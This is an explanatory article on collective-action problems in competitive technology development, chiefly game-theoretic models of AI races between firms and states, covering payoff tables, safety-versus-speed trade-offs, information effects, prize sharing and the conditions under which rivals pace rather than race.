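# Collective-action problems in regulating competitive technology development

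## When a technology race becomes a collective-action problem

In a collective-action problem, each actor does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had chosen jointly. Races to build a powerful technology can take this form. Every company and state in the race may prefer that everyone test thoroughly and move slowly, yet each may cut corners because it expects to lose to a rival that does so first. Governments have faced versions of this problem in protecting the ozone layer and the climate, keeping oil out of the sea, and limiting nuclear and biological weapons. The main current case is artificial intelligence (AI). In the AI debate, "racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means deliberately holding development to a speed that safety work can match. The second term appears in the title of *Pacing the frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees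 of leading AI companies (cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call an uncompensated effect on other people an externality. Sandler (2004) explains in *Future Perfect* that self-interest leads markets to an efficient result only when there are no externalities. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at the AI company OpenAI, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Brake failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the sale. A company that does not pay for such harm has too little reason to prevent it, and a serious AI failure could harm far more bystanders than a faulty brake.

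Protection from such harm is hard to sell. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, classify international examples by these two properties. An oil reserve is both excludable and rivalrous, a satellite network is only excludable, and ocean fish are only rivalrous. A stable climate is neither, which makes it a public good. They suggest that AI safety may also be a public good, since a developer bears the whole cost of its safety work while everyone benefits.

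That invites free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any oneself. People can free ride on what others contribute, such as money for a shared project, or on what others refrain from doing, such as polluting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats these as separate cases, and a race mostly involves the second.

### Two developers, careful or fast

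Suppose two developers must each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The third column below gives their payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same numbers in *Against racing to AGI* and stress that the ranking matters more than the exact values.

| Developer A | Developer B | Payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs with a shared loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
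| careful | fast | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| fast | careful | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| fast | fast | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore gets one more point by being fast, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both are fast and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful.

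This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The game is in equilibrium when both developers go fast, because neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is not in equilibrium when both are careful, because either could gain a point by switching to speed. Promises do not help much, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise to be careful still earns more by breaking its own.

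The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners to make the idea accessible to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### A loss that both developers share

Now suppose that fast development by either developer risks an accident that would hurt both. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-five chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 2. The last column of the table subtracts this 2 from both players' payoffs whenever at least one of them is fast.

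If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and 2 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets −2 by being careful and −1 by being fast. A's best choice therefore depends on B's. The game has two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both are fast. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate if enough others do, but not otherwise.

The switch happens because the shared loss (2) is bigger than the gain from being the only fast developer (4 − 3 = 1). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the same condition for two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If *A* is the value of getting there first, *B* the value of getting there second, and *x* the chance that a careful state beats an accelerating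 one, a state gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating alone. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared loss *c*, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

Both developers being fast remains an equilibrium however large the loss becomes, because a developer facing a fast rival suffers the loss anyway and may as well be fast too. This depends entirely on the assumption that one fast developer is enough to cause the full loss. If one fast developer caused a loss of 2 and two caused a loss of 4, a developer facing a fast rival would get −2 by being careful and −3 by being fast, and both being careful would be the only equilibrium.

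Formal models of AI races disagree about whether the danger of a shared catastrophe can make competitors hold back. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning, and its win would be safe, so its own restraint lowers the danger. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and are fairly sure that the technology is possible, and a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the model's formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from the catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, but a mutual race remains stable until the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, the states face a coordination game in which either outcome is stable. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the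 laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker result that when the prize is nearly winner-takes-all, the size of the shared catastrophe does not affect whether competitors wait or deploy.

### Governments can bind developers, but nobody binds governments

Within one country, the standard remedy for the two developers' problem is for the government to fine any developer that goes fast. A fine of 2 lowers the payoff from going fast alone from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both go fast from 1 to −1. Careful development is then the better choice whether the rival is fast or careful, which removes the bad equilibrium. The fine equals the shared loss, but only a developer that chooses speed pays it. Any fine above 1 would work in this example.

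Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason established industries do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for a good part of their safety failures. This probably explains why drug companies do not do so, even though they also gain by reaching the market early.

Countries have no authority above them to levy the fine. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls this international anarchy and adds the practical difficulty that people can copy and alter AI software and developers can train systems covertly. A government deciding whether to regulate therefore faces the same choice as developers, with strict domestic rules as the "careful" option and lax rules as the "fast" one.

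The two levels also interfere with each other. AI companies can relocate fairly easily, as Askell and colleagues point out, so strict rules in one country may lead governments to compete for developers. Governments also contain groups with their own interests. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American ruling party whose desire to keep the presidency at the next four-year election can favour short-term decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

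### What a prize for being first changes

In a technology race, competitors gain by being ahead, so one competitor's caution directly improves its rival's chances. This makes pollution, the textbook collective-action problem, a slightly misleading guide to races. A factory that skips its filters saves the same amount of money whether or not its neighbours use theirs, and it saves no more by polluting first.

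The gain may also be permanent. Advocates of racing to AGI expect it to bring what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says opponents of a slowdown often appeal to such an advantage.

Agreements are harder to enforce when one side can win permanently. If a state breaks a pollution agreement this year, the others can retaliate next year, and that threat can deter cheating when no one knows which round will be the last. Winning a race to AGI would end the game, so the losers could not retaliate later. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

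The prize may not be this large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that domination might require a lead of many steps, which a rival could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. To reflect these doubts, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. With that change alone, racing is no longer better than being careful when the rival is careful. They also warn that racing can be self-fulfilling, since a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues add that a race may have no finish line, and that a company entering late can learn from the leader's research and benefit from clearer rules.

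### Which problems are easier to solve

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) applies to AI several ways that social scientists distinguish easy collective-action problems from hard ones. Its main distinction is whether individual and collective interests converge, as when developers would all gain from a common technical platform, or diverge, as in an adversarial race. On this view, a shared loss makes a race easier to resolve because it brings the competitors' interests closer together, although mistrust can still keep them racing.

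The type of good matters as well. According to de Neufville's own summary of the paper (2021), interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous, because its supplier can restrict it to those who pay and the supply does not run out. Protection from a global catastrophe is not excludable. It also matters whether success depends on one actor or on many. A single laboratory could discover a useful safety technique, and a rich state could pay for the research out of self-interest. Restraint is harder because everyone has to be careful when one fast developer can cause a catastrophe.

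De Neufville and Baum group the solutions into government regulation, private markets and community self-organising, and conclude that none covers every case. The American nuclear industry combines self-organising with government regulation. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that the institute has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and suggest that this may be because it is backed by a government regulator with real sanctions.

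For any particular race, Askell and colleagues reduce the question to an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival being careful. The developer should be careful too if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where the four letters stand for the payoffs in the table below. (The *c* here is a payoff and has nothing to do with the shared cost above.) Each term yields one factor that favours cooperation.

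| Factor | What helps | Term | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | more confidence that the rival will be careful | *p* | varies |
| Shared upside | a better result when both are careful | *a* | 3 |
| Low exposure | a smaller cost of being careful alone | *b* | 0 |
| Low advantage | a smaller gain from being fast alone | *c* | 4 |
| Shared downside | a worse result when both are fast | *d* | 1 |

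With these values the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so no amount of trust makes care the better choice. Once the payoffs include the shared loss of 2, care is better when *p* exceeds one half. For any shared loss *L* above 1, care is better when *p* > 1/*L*, so a larger loss requires less trust. A loss of 10 would require only a little over 10 per cent confidence in the rival.

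Policies usually change several terms at once. Liability for accidents, for example, lowers both *c* and *d*. A close race increases the temptation represented by *c*. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality simplifies the real decision, since developers invest in safety to varying degrees, may underinvest unintentionally, and cannot always tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. Developers can also cooperate in this sense while still competing, by agreeing on a level of safety and racing on everything else.

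### Races that are not dangerous

Some races are harmless or useful. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, AI races "are not necessarily dangerous" and might bring beneficial systems sooner. They become dangerous when the individual interest in speed diverges from the collective interest in safety. A price war is a collective-action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from solving that problem by fixing prices.

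Everyone in a race can also be better off going fast. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses, two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so without risk there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they do not lose their winnings to the risk they have built up. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of losing the winnings passes about 13 per cent, although the unsafe choice still earns a player more in every round.

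## How the prize for being first reduces spending on safety

A developer in a race decides how much of its staff, computing power and time to devote to safety, and resources used for safety cannot be used to get ahead. Several models treat this trade-off as a single decision that all competitors make at once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* classes two of the main models as static games, because competitors in them cannot change course after seeing what a rival does.

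### What a team gains by cutting corners

The older of the two models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

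The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, since only the winner switches its AI on.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

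Teams' capabilities run from 0 to μ, so a higher μ makes skill matter more compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That can make up for any gap in skill when μ is 1, but only a small gap when μ is 10. Risk falls as μ rises in every version of the model. μ depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change it, except perhaps steer research towards approaches where skipping precautions gives little advantage.

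Cutting safety makes a team likelier to win but makes each win worth less. If *p* is a team's chance of winning and its rival is equally careful, a small cut pays when

(relative rise in *p*) × *e* > (relative fall in *s*)

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, also compares the relative loss of safety with the relative gain in the chance of winning. With an enmity of 0.5, a 1 per cent cut in safety is worthwhile for a developer only if it raises the chance of winning by more than about 2 per cent of its current value, say from 50 per cent to just over 51. So a prize for being first leads developers to cut corners only if doing so speeds them up enough.

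### Three states of knowledge

How much the teams cut safety depends on what they know about one another. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *se*ε/μ on average. It also loses ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/*n* on average. The gain and loss are equal at the equilibrium, *s* = μ/(*en*). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

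If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', a weak team has little to lose by taking risks, because it would rarely win by being careful. In equilibrium each team chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. The most capable team always wins, and the danger comes from races in which even that team is weak.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If enmity *e* is 0.5, the top two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can stay behind and expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or overtake by choosing a level just under 0.3 and expect almost 0.3. It would overtake, so the leader has to lower its safety level. At 0.4, staying behind is worth 0.2 and overtaking slightly less, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose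 and still win is Δ/*e*. In this example the more capable team wins, as it would if both teams were perfectly safe, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If the teams had the same capabilities but did not know each other's, and μ were 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, leaving a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the runner-up's capability were 0.3 instead of 0.7, a leader that knew this would be completely safe, while one that did not would still run the 40 per cent risk. In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities therefore reduces the risk when the leader is far ahead but increases it when the race is close.

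Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | μ/*en* | 1 − μ/*en*, or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| only their own | *x*/*k* | 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ < *k*, otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ *e* |

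For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, *k* is 1.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, *s* = 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1 and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or 56 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 1 − 1/1.5 + 0.125/1.5, or 42 per cent. The next table gives other cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
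|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

According to the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support only part of this. Complete ignorance is always the safest state, but going from private to public knowledge lowers the risk in the first and last rows. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper, for cases where both μ and enmity are low. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once μ passes about 1.67. This is because a risky race under public knowledge only requires the top two teams to be close, while under private knowledge it requires every team to be weak, which quickly becomes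 unlikely as the range of capabilities widens.

### More teams and more enmity

When μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three columns. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, this happens because a team's safety level matters only if that team wins. Each team wins half the time with two teams but only a fifth of the time with five, so the harm it expects from cutting safety falls, while the gain in its chance of winning stays at ε/μ. When every team's capability is public, extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

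Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk under private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that encouraging groups to merge usually helps.

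Enmity is the difference between winning and losing, so it determines how much safety a team will give up to win. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50 per cent when two teams have no information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, although secrecy meant to reduce the danger from public knowledge can make trust harder to build.

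### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score wins for certain, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up for two states but add luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

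exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues'.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. When *m* is close to 0, chance almost entirely determines the winner, so cutting safety barely improves the odds and both states choose full safety.

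In both papers, states are safest when they do not know even their own capabilities, and public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge in a decisive race with high enmity. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge becomes the safer of the two when luck matters enough. In their simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when it is below. This is because states that know they are evenly matched quickly stop cutting corners once doing so becomes a less reliable way to win. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and these states adjust more slowly.

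I would not read the reversal as a strong case for secrecy in decisive races.

When luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent for these values whether knowledge is private or public, so secrecy brings almost no benefit in that case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a race, while progress is uncertain, and privacy is better near the end. To follow that advice, states would have to know which stage they are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can by itself make a race more dangerous.

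The historical examples fit the model loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. This example shows how a state that wrongly thinks it is behind can race hard, but it concerns the number of missiles and provides little evidence about safety.

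The atomic bomb is closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible. The United States went ahead with Trinity, the first nuclear test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. Greater decisiveness may explain the move toward secrecy and haste, but so may the war, which gave everyone involved another reason for both.

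### Racing when winning has a negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms with limited resources instead of teams of differing skill. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning about extra teams probably applies here too, since a firm with many rivals is unlikely to be the one whose precautions matter.

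In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

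Suppose, for illustration, that a safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so a firm with no rivals would abandon the project. But losing to a rival is worth −2, so a firm that expects a rival to build AGI would still rather win. Every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but each prefers building it to letting another firm do so. The expected loss of 2 from catastrophe is the same whether a firm wins or loses, so it cancels out when the firm compares the two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on the same cancellation for its finding that the size of a catastrophe may not deter anyone.

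The cancellation depends on the belief that somebody will build AGI even if one firm withdraws. If a firm's withdrawal cut its rivals' chance of success to below 60 per cent, its expected loss from withdrawing would be less than 1.2, and withdrawing would be better than winning. The cancellation also depends on the firms being equally careful. A firm that considers itself safer than its rivals has an extra reason to race, and several firms can believe this about themselves at once.

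### One firm's restraint

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's caution can change a firm's best choice. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Presumably the competitors have less reason to fear losing first place and can spend more on safety themselves. According to UChicago Harris, the model also helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. Common rules would ease the competitive pressure on their firms, which no firm can escape alone.

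How much one firm can achieve this way is less clear. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Gan adds that, depending on how the prize works, rivals may not slow down in response at all. A voluntary commitment can therefore help in both models, but in Gan's it is a poor substitute for a rule that binds everyone.

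### Why restricting resources can backfire

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, so limiting access to computing power delays it. Whether a limit also lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed, so a limit makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above that number, extra resources make doom more likely, so a limit reduces the risk.

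Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A government project that put safety first could also help, even though it would add a competitor, because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious. These policies would be difficult to apply because a regulator would need to know whether the market has more or fewer competitors than the critical number. That depends on how large the prize is and how likely doom is, and people disagree widely about both.

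### If the winner does not take everything

Sharing the prize makes losing less painful, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study this kind of sharing. Suppose two teams have μ = 1, and sharing raises the value each places on its rival's success from half to three-quarters of the value of its own. Enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk falls from 42 to 23 per cent if capabilities are public, or from 56 to 47 per cent if they are private.

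The private case responds less because enmity is not the only motive there. Even as enmity approaches zero, the formula gives a one-in-three chance of disaster. A team that held back would let weaker, less careful teams win, so even a team with no selfish interest in winning stays in the race. This result does not hold when the model includes luck. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, states choose full safety as enmity disappears.

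Gan tests the assumption by removing the contest for the prize. In the baseline, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose one pace together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Removing the contest closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between these outcomes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap.

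These shares depend on whether the contest is removed before or after the other cause of excessive speed, which is that each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the baseline and 44 per cent in the lower-risk case. Gan set the labs' sensitivity to the prize so that they would race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore show how much the contest would have to contribute to produce such a race, and are not evidence that real labs respond this strongly.

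Labs could also end the contest by publishing all their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in Gan's model the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns teams that learn how capable a rival is without gaining that capability. Real labs would fall short of full, immediate publication, since they publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

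Without an advantage to moving first, the problem can reverse. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may then delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, so too few enter the market. Similarly, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or if the rivalry is only moderate.

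### If safety does not always cost speed

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability in their model, so every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system may need to be safe in some respects to work in the real world at all. Competition would then encourage those precautions, and developers would face a trade-off only when further precautions slowed them down without making their products work better. Protection against rare catastrophes is probably one of these further precautions, because a product can sell well for years without it.

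*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* begins with a simple model in which two players with equal resources race towards safety. The essay then identifies the unrealistic assumptions behind this result and removes some of them. The essay is stronger evidence that the direction of a race depends on the model's assumptions than that real developers will compete to be safe.

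Safety also needs time as well as money. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up over time, partly without any dedicated computing power. Requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, while the race continues, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. The chance is 4 per cent when the labs slow down together.

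### If disaster does not strike everyone equally

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leading team takes more risk if a disaster would hurt every team than if it would hurt only the team that causes it. A shared disaster makes staying behind less attractive, because the loser suffers from the winner's carelessness. Suppose enmity, *e*, is 0.5 and the capability gap is 0.2. If disaster is shared, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up. If disaster hurts only the team that causes it, the runner-up is sure of 1 − *e*, or 0.5, by staying behind, so the leader can raise safety to 0.7. The chance of disaster then falls from 60 to 30 per cent. In general, limiting the harm to the team that causes it multiplies the chance of disaster by *e*.

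Competitors may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind more than autocracies. They find that safety rises, or at least does not fall, when competitors mind a disaster more on average. A democracy facing a less concerned autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy.

Another version of the model allows either state to cause a disaster, not only the winner, since states often run several risky tests before anyone succeeds. If both states' precautions count equally towards overall safety, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, each state's safety level falls to 55 per cent of what it would have been if only the winner could cause a disaster, provided that original level was below the maximum.

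The people most exposed to a disaster may not be part of the race. In Gan's model, labs choosing jointly consider only what they themselves stand to lose, so labs that had fully solved the collective-action problem among themselves could still move faster than the public would want.

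## How rivals respond to each other as a race goes on

Most of the models so far have competitors choose once how careful to be. Real developers watch each other and can change speed at any time, so a developer thinking of slowing down has to guess what its rivals will do next. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote two chief executives on this problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

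### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists wrote two months later, examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a regulator. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Capability adds up over time, so two years at half speed bring as much progress as one year of racing. Safety research and institutions also advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The safety threshold is the highest capability they can handle at a given moment.

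There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rises or stays the same as the gap between capability and safety widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

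Pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead when it reaches the threshold, it slows to that speed while the other catches up, and then the two continue side by side.

### The hazard at which pacing becomes possible

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose both firms start level on the threshold and discount future profits at rate *r*. If both pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β), and the whole stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an extra discount, so the stream is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing pays at least as much as racing when

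λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the right side is 0.05, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster a year.

This inequality marks the point where pacing becomes an equilibrium, even though it compares two joint outcomes and neither firm can choose a joint outcome alone. A firm that breaks away and races is always at the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race, and the worst its rival can do is keep level. Breaking away therefore guarantees it at least the joint-racing payoff. Pacing cannot last if that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, but if it is lower, the prospect of a joint race is enough to keep both firms pacing.

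Passing the 5 per cent mark does not end a race already under way. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, slowing to speed *g* gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. Slowing is worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. This second cutoff is 0.15 when α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium | In the example |
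|---|---|---|
| less than (1 − *g*)(α − β) | only racing | below 0.05 |
| between the two cutoffs | racing or pacing | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| more than (1 − *g*)α | only pacing | above 0.15 |

The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)β apart, which is the profit growth a firm gains when its rival slows down too. The more a firm suffers from its rival's progress, the wider the range of hazards in which both could end up racing although both would prefer to pace. If the hazard varies with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a joint race from the threshold the same value as the varying one does.

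The ability to respond matters a great deal in the middle range. With a hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.15, a firm's profits are worth 10 times their current yearly level if both firms pace and 6.7 times if both race. If the firms had to fix their speeds forever, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a pacing rival would be worth 20 times that level and pacing against a racing rival 3.3 times. If each firm can see the other speed up and immediately match it, neither can get the payoff of 20, and they are in a coordination game instead.

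Rivals can still fail to coordinate. In one of the paper's examples, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Slowing down until the rival caught up would reduce the firm's payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to keep it racing.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no collective-action problem with each other. As with Gan's labs, the public may still want them to slow down, because 5 per cent a year is a very high risk for everyone else to bear.

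### Starting late, and faster safety work

The longer a race has gone on, the less likely evenly matched firms are to end it themselves, because pacing is harder to reach when capability is already well above the threshold. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait for safety to catch up. With the same hazard of 0.10 and discount rate of 0.15 as before, two of these firms prefer to pause together only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, even under the strategies that would have kept them pacing had they started at the threshold.

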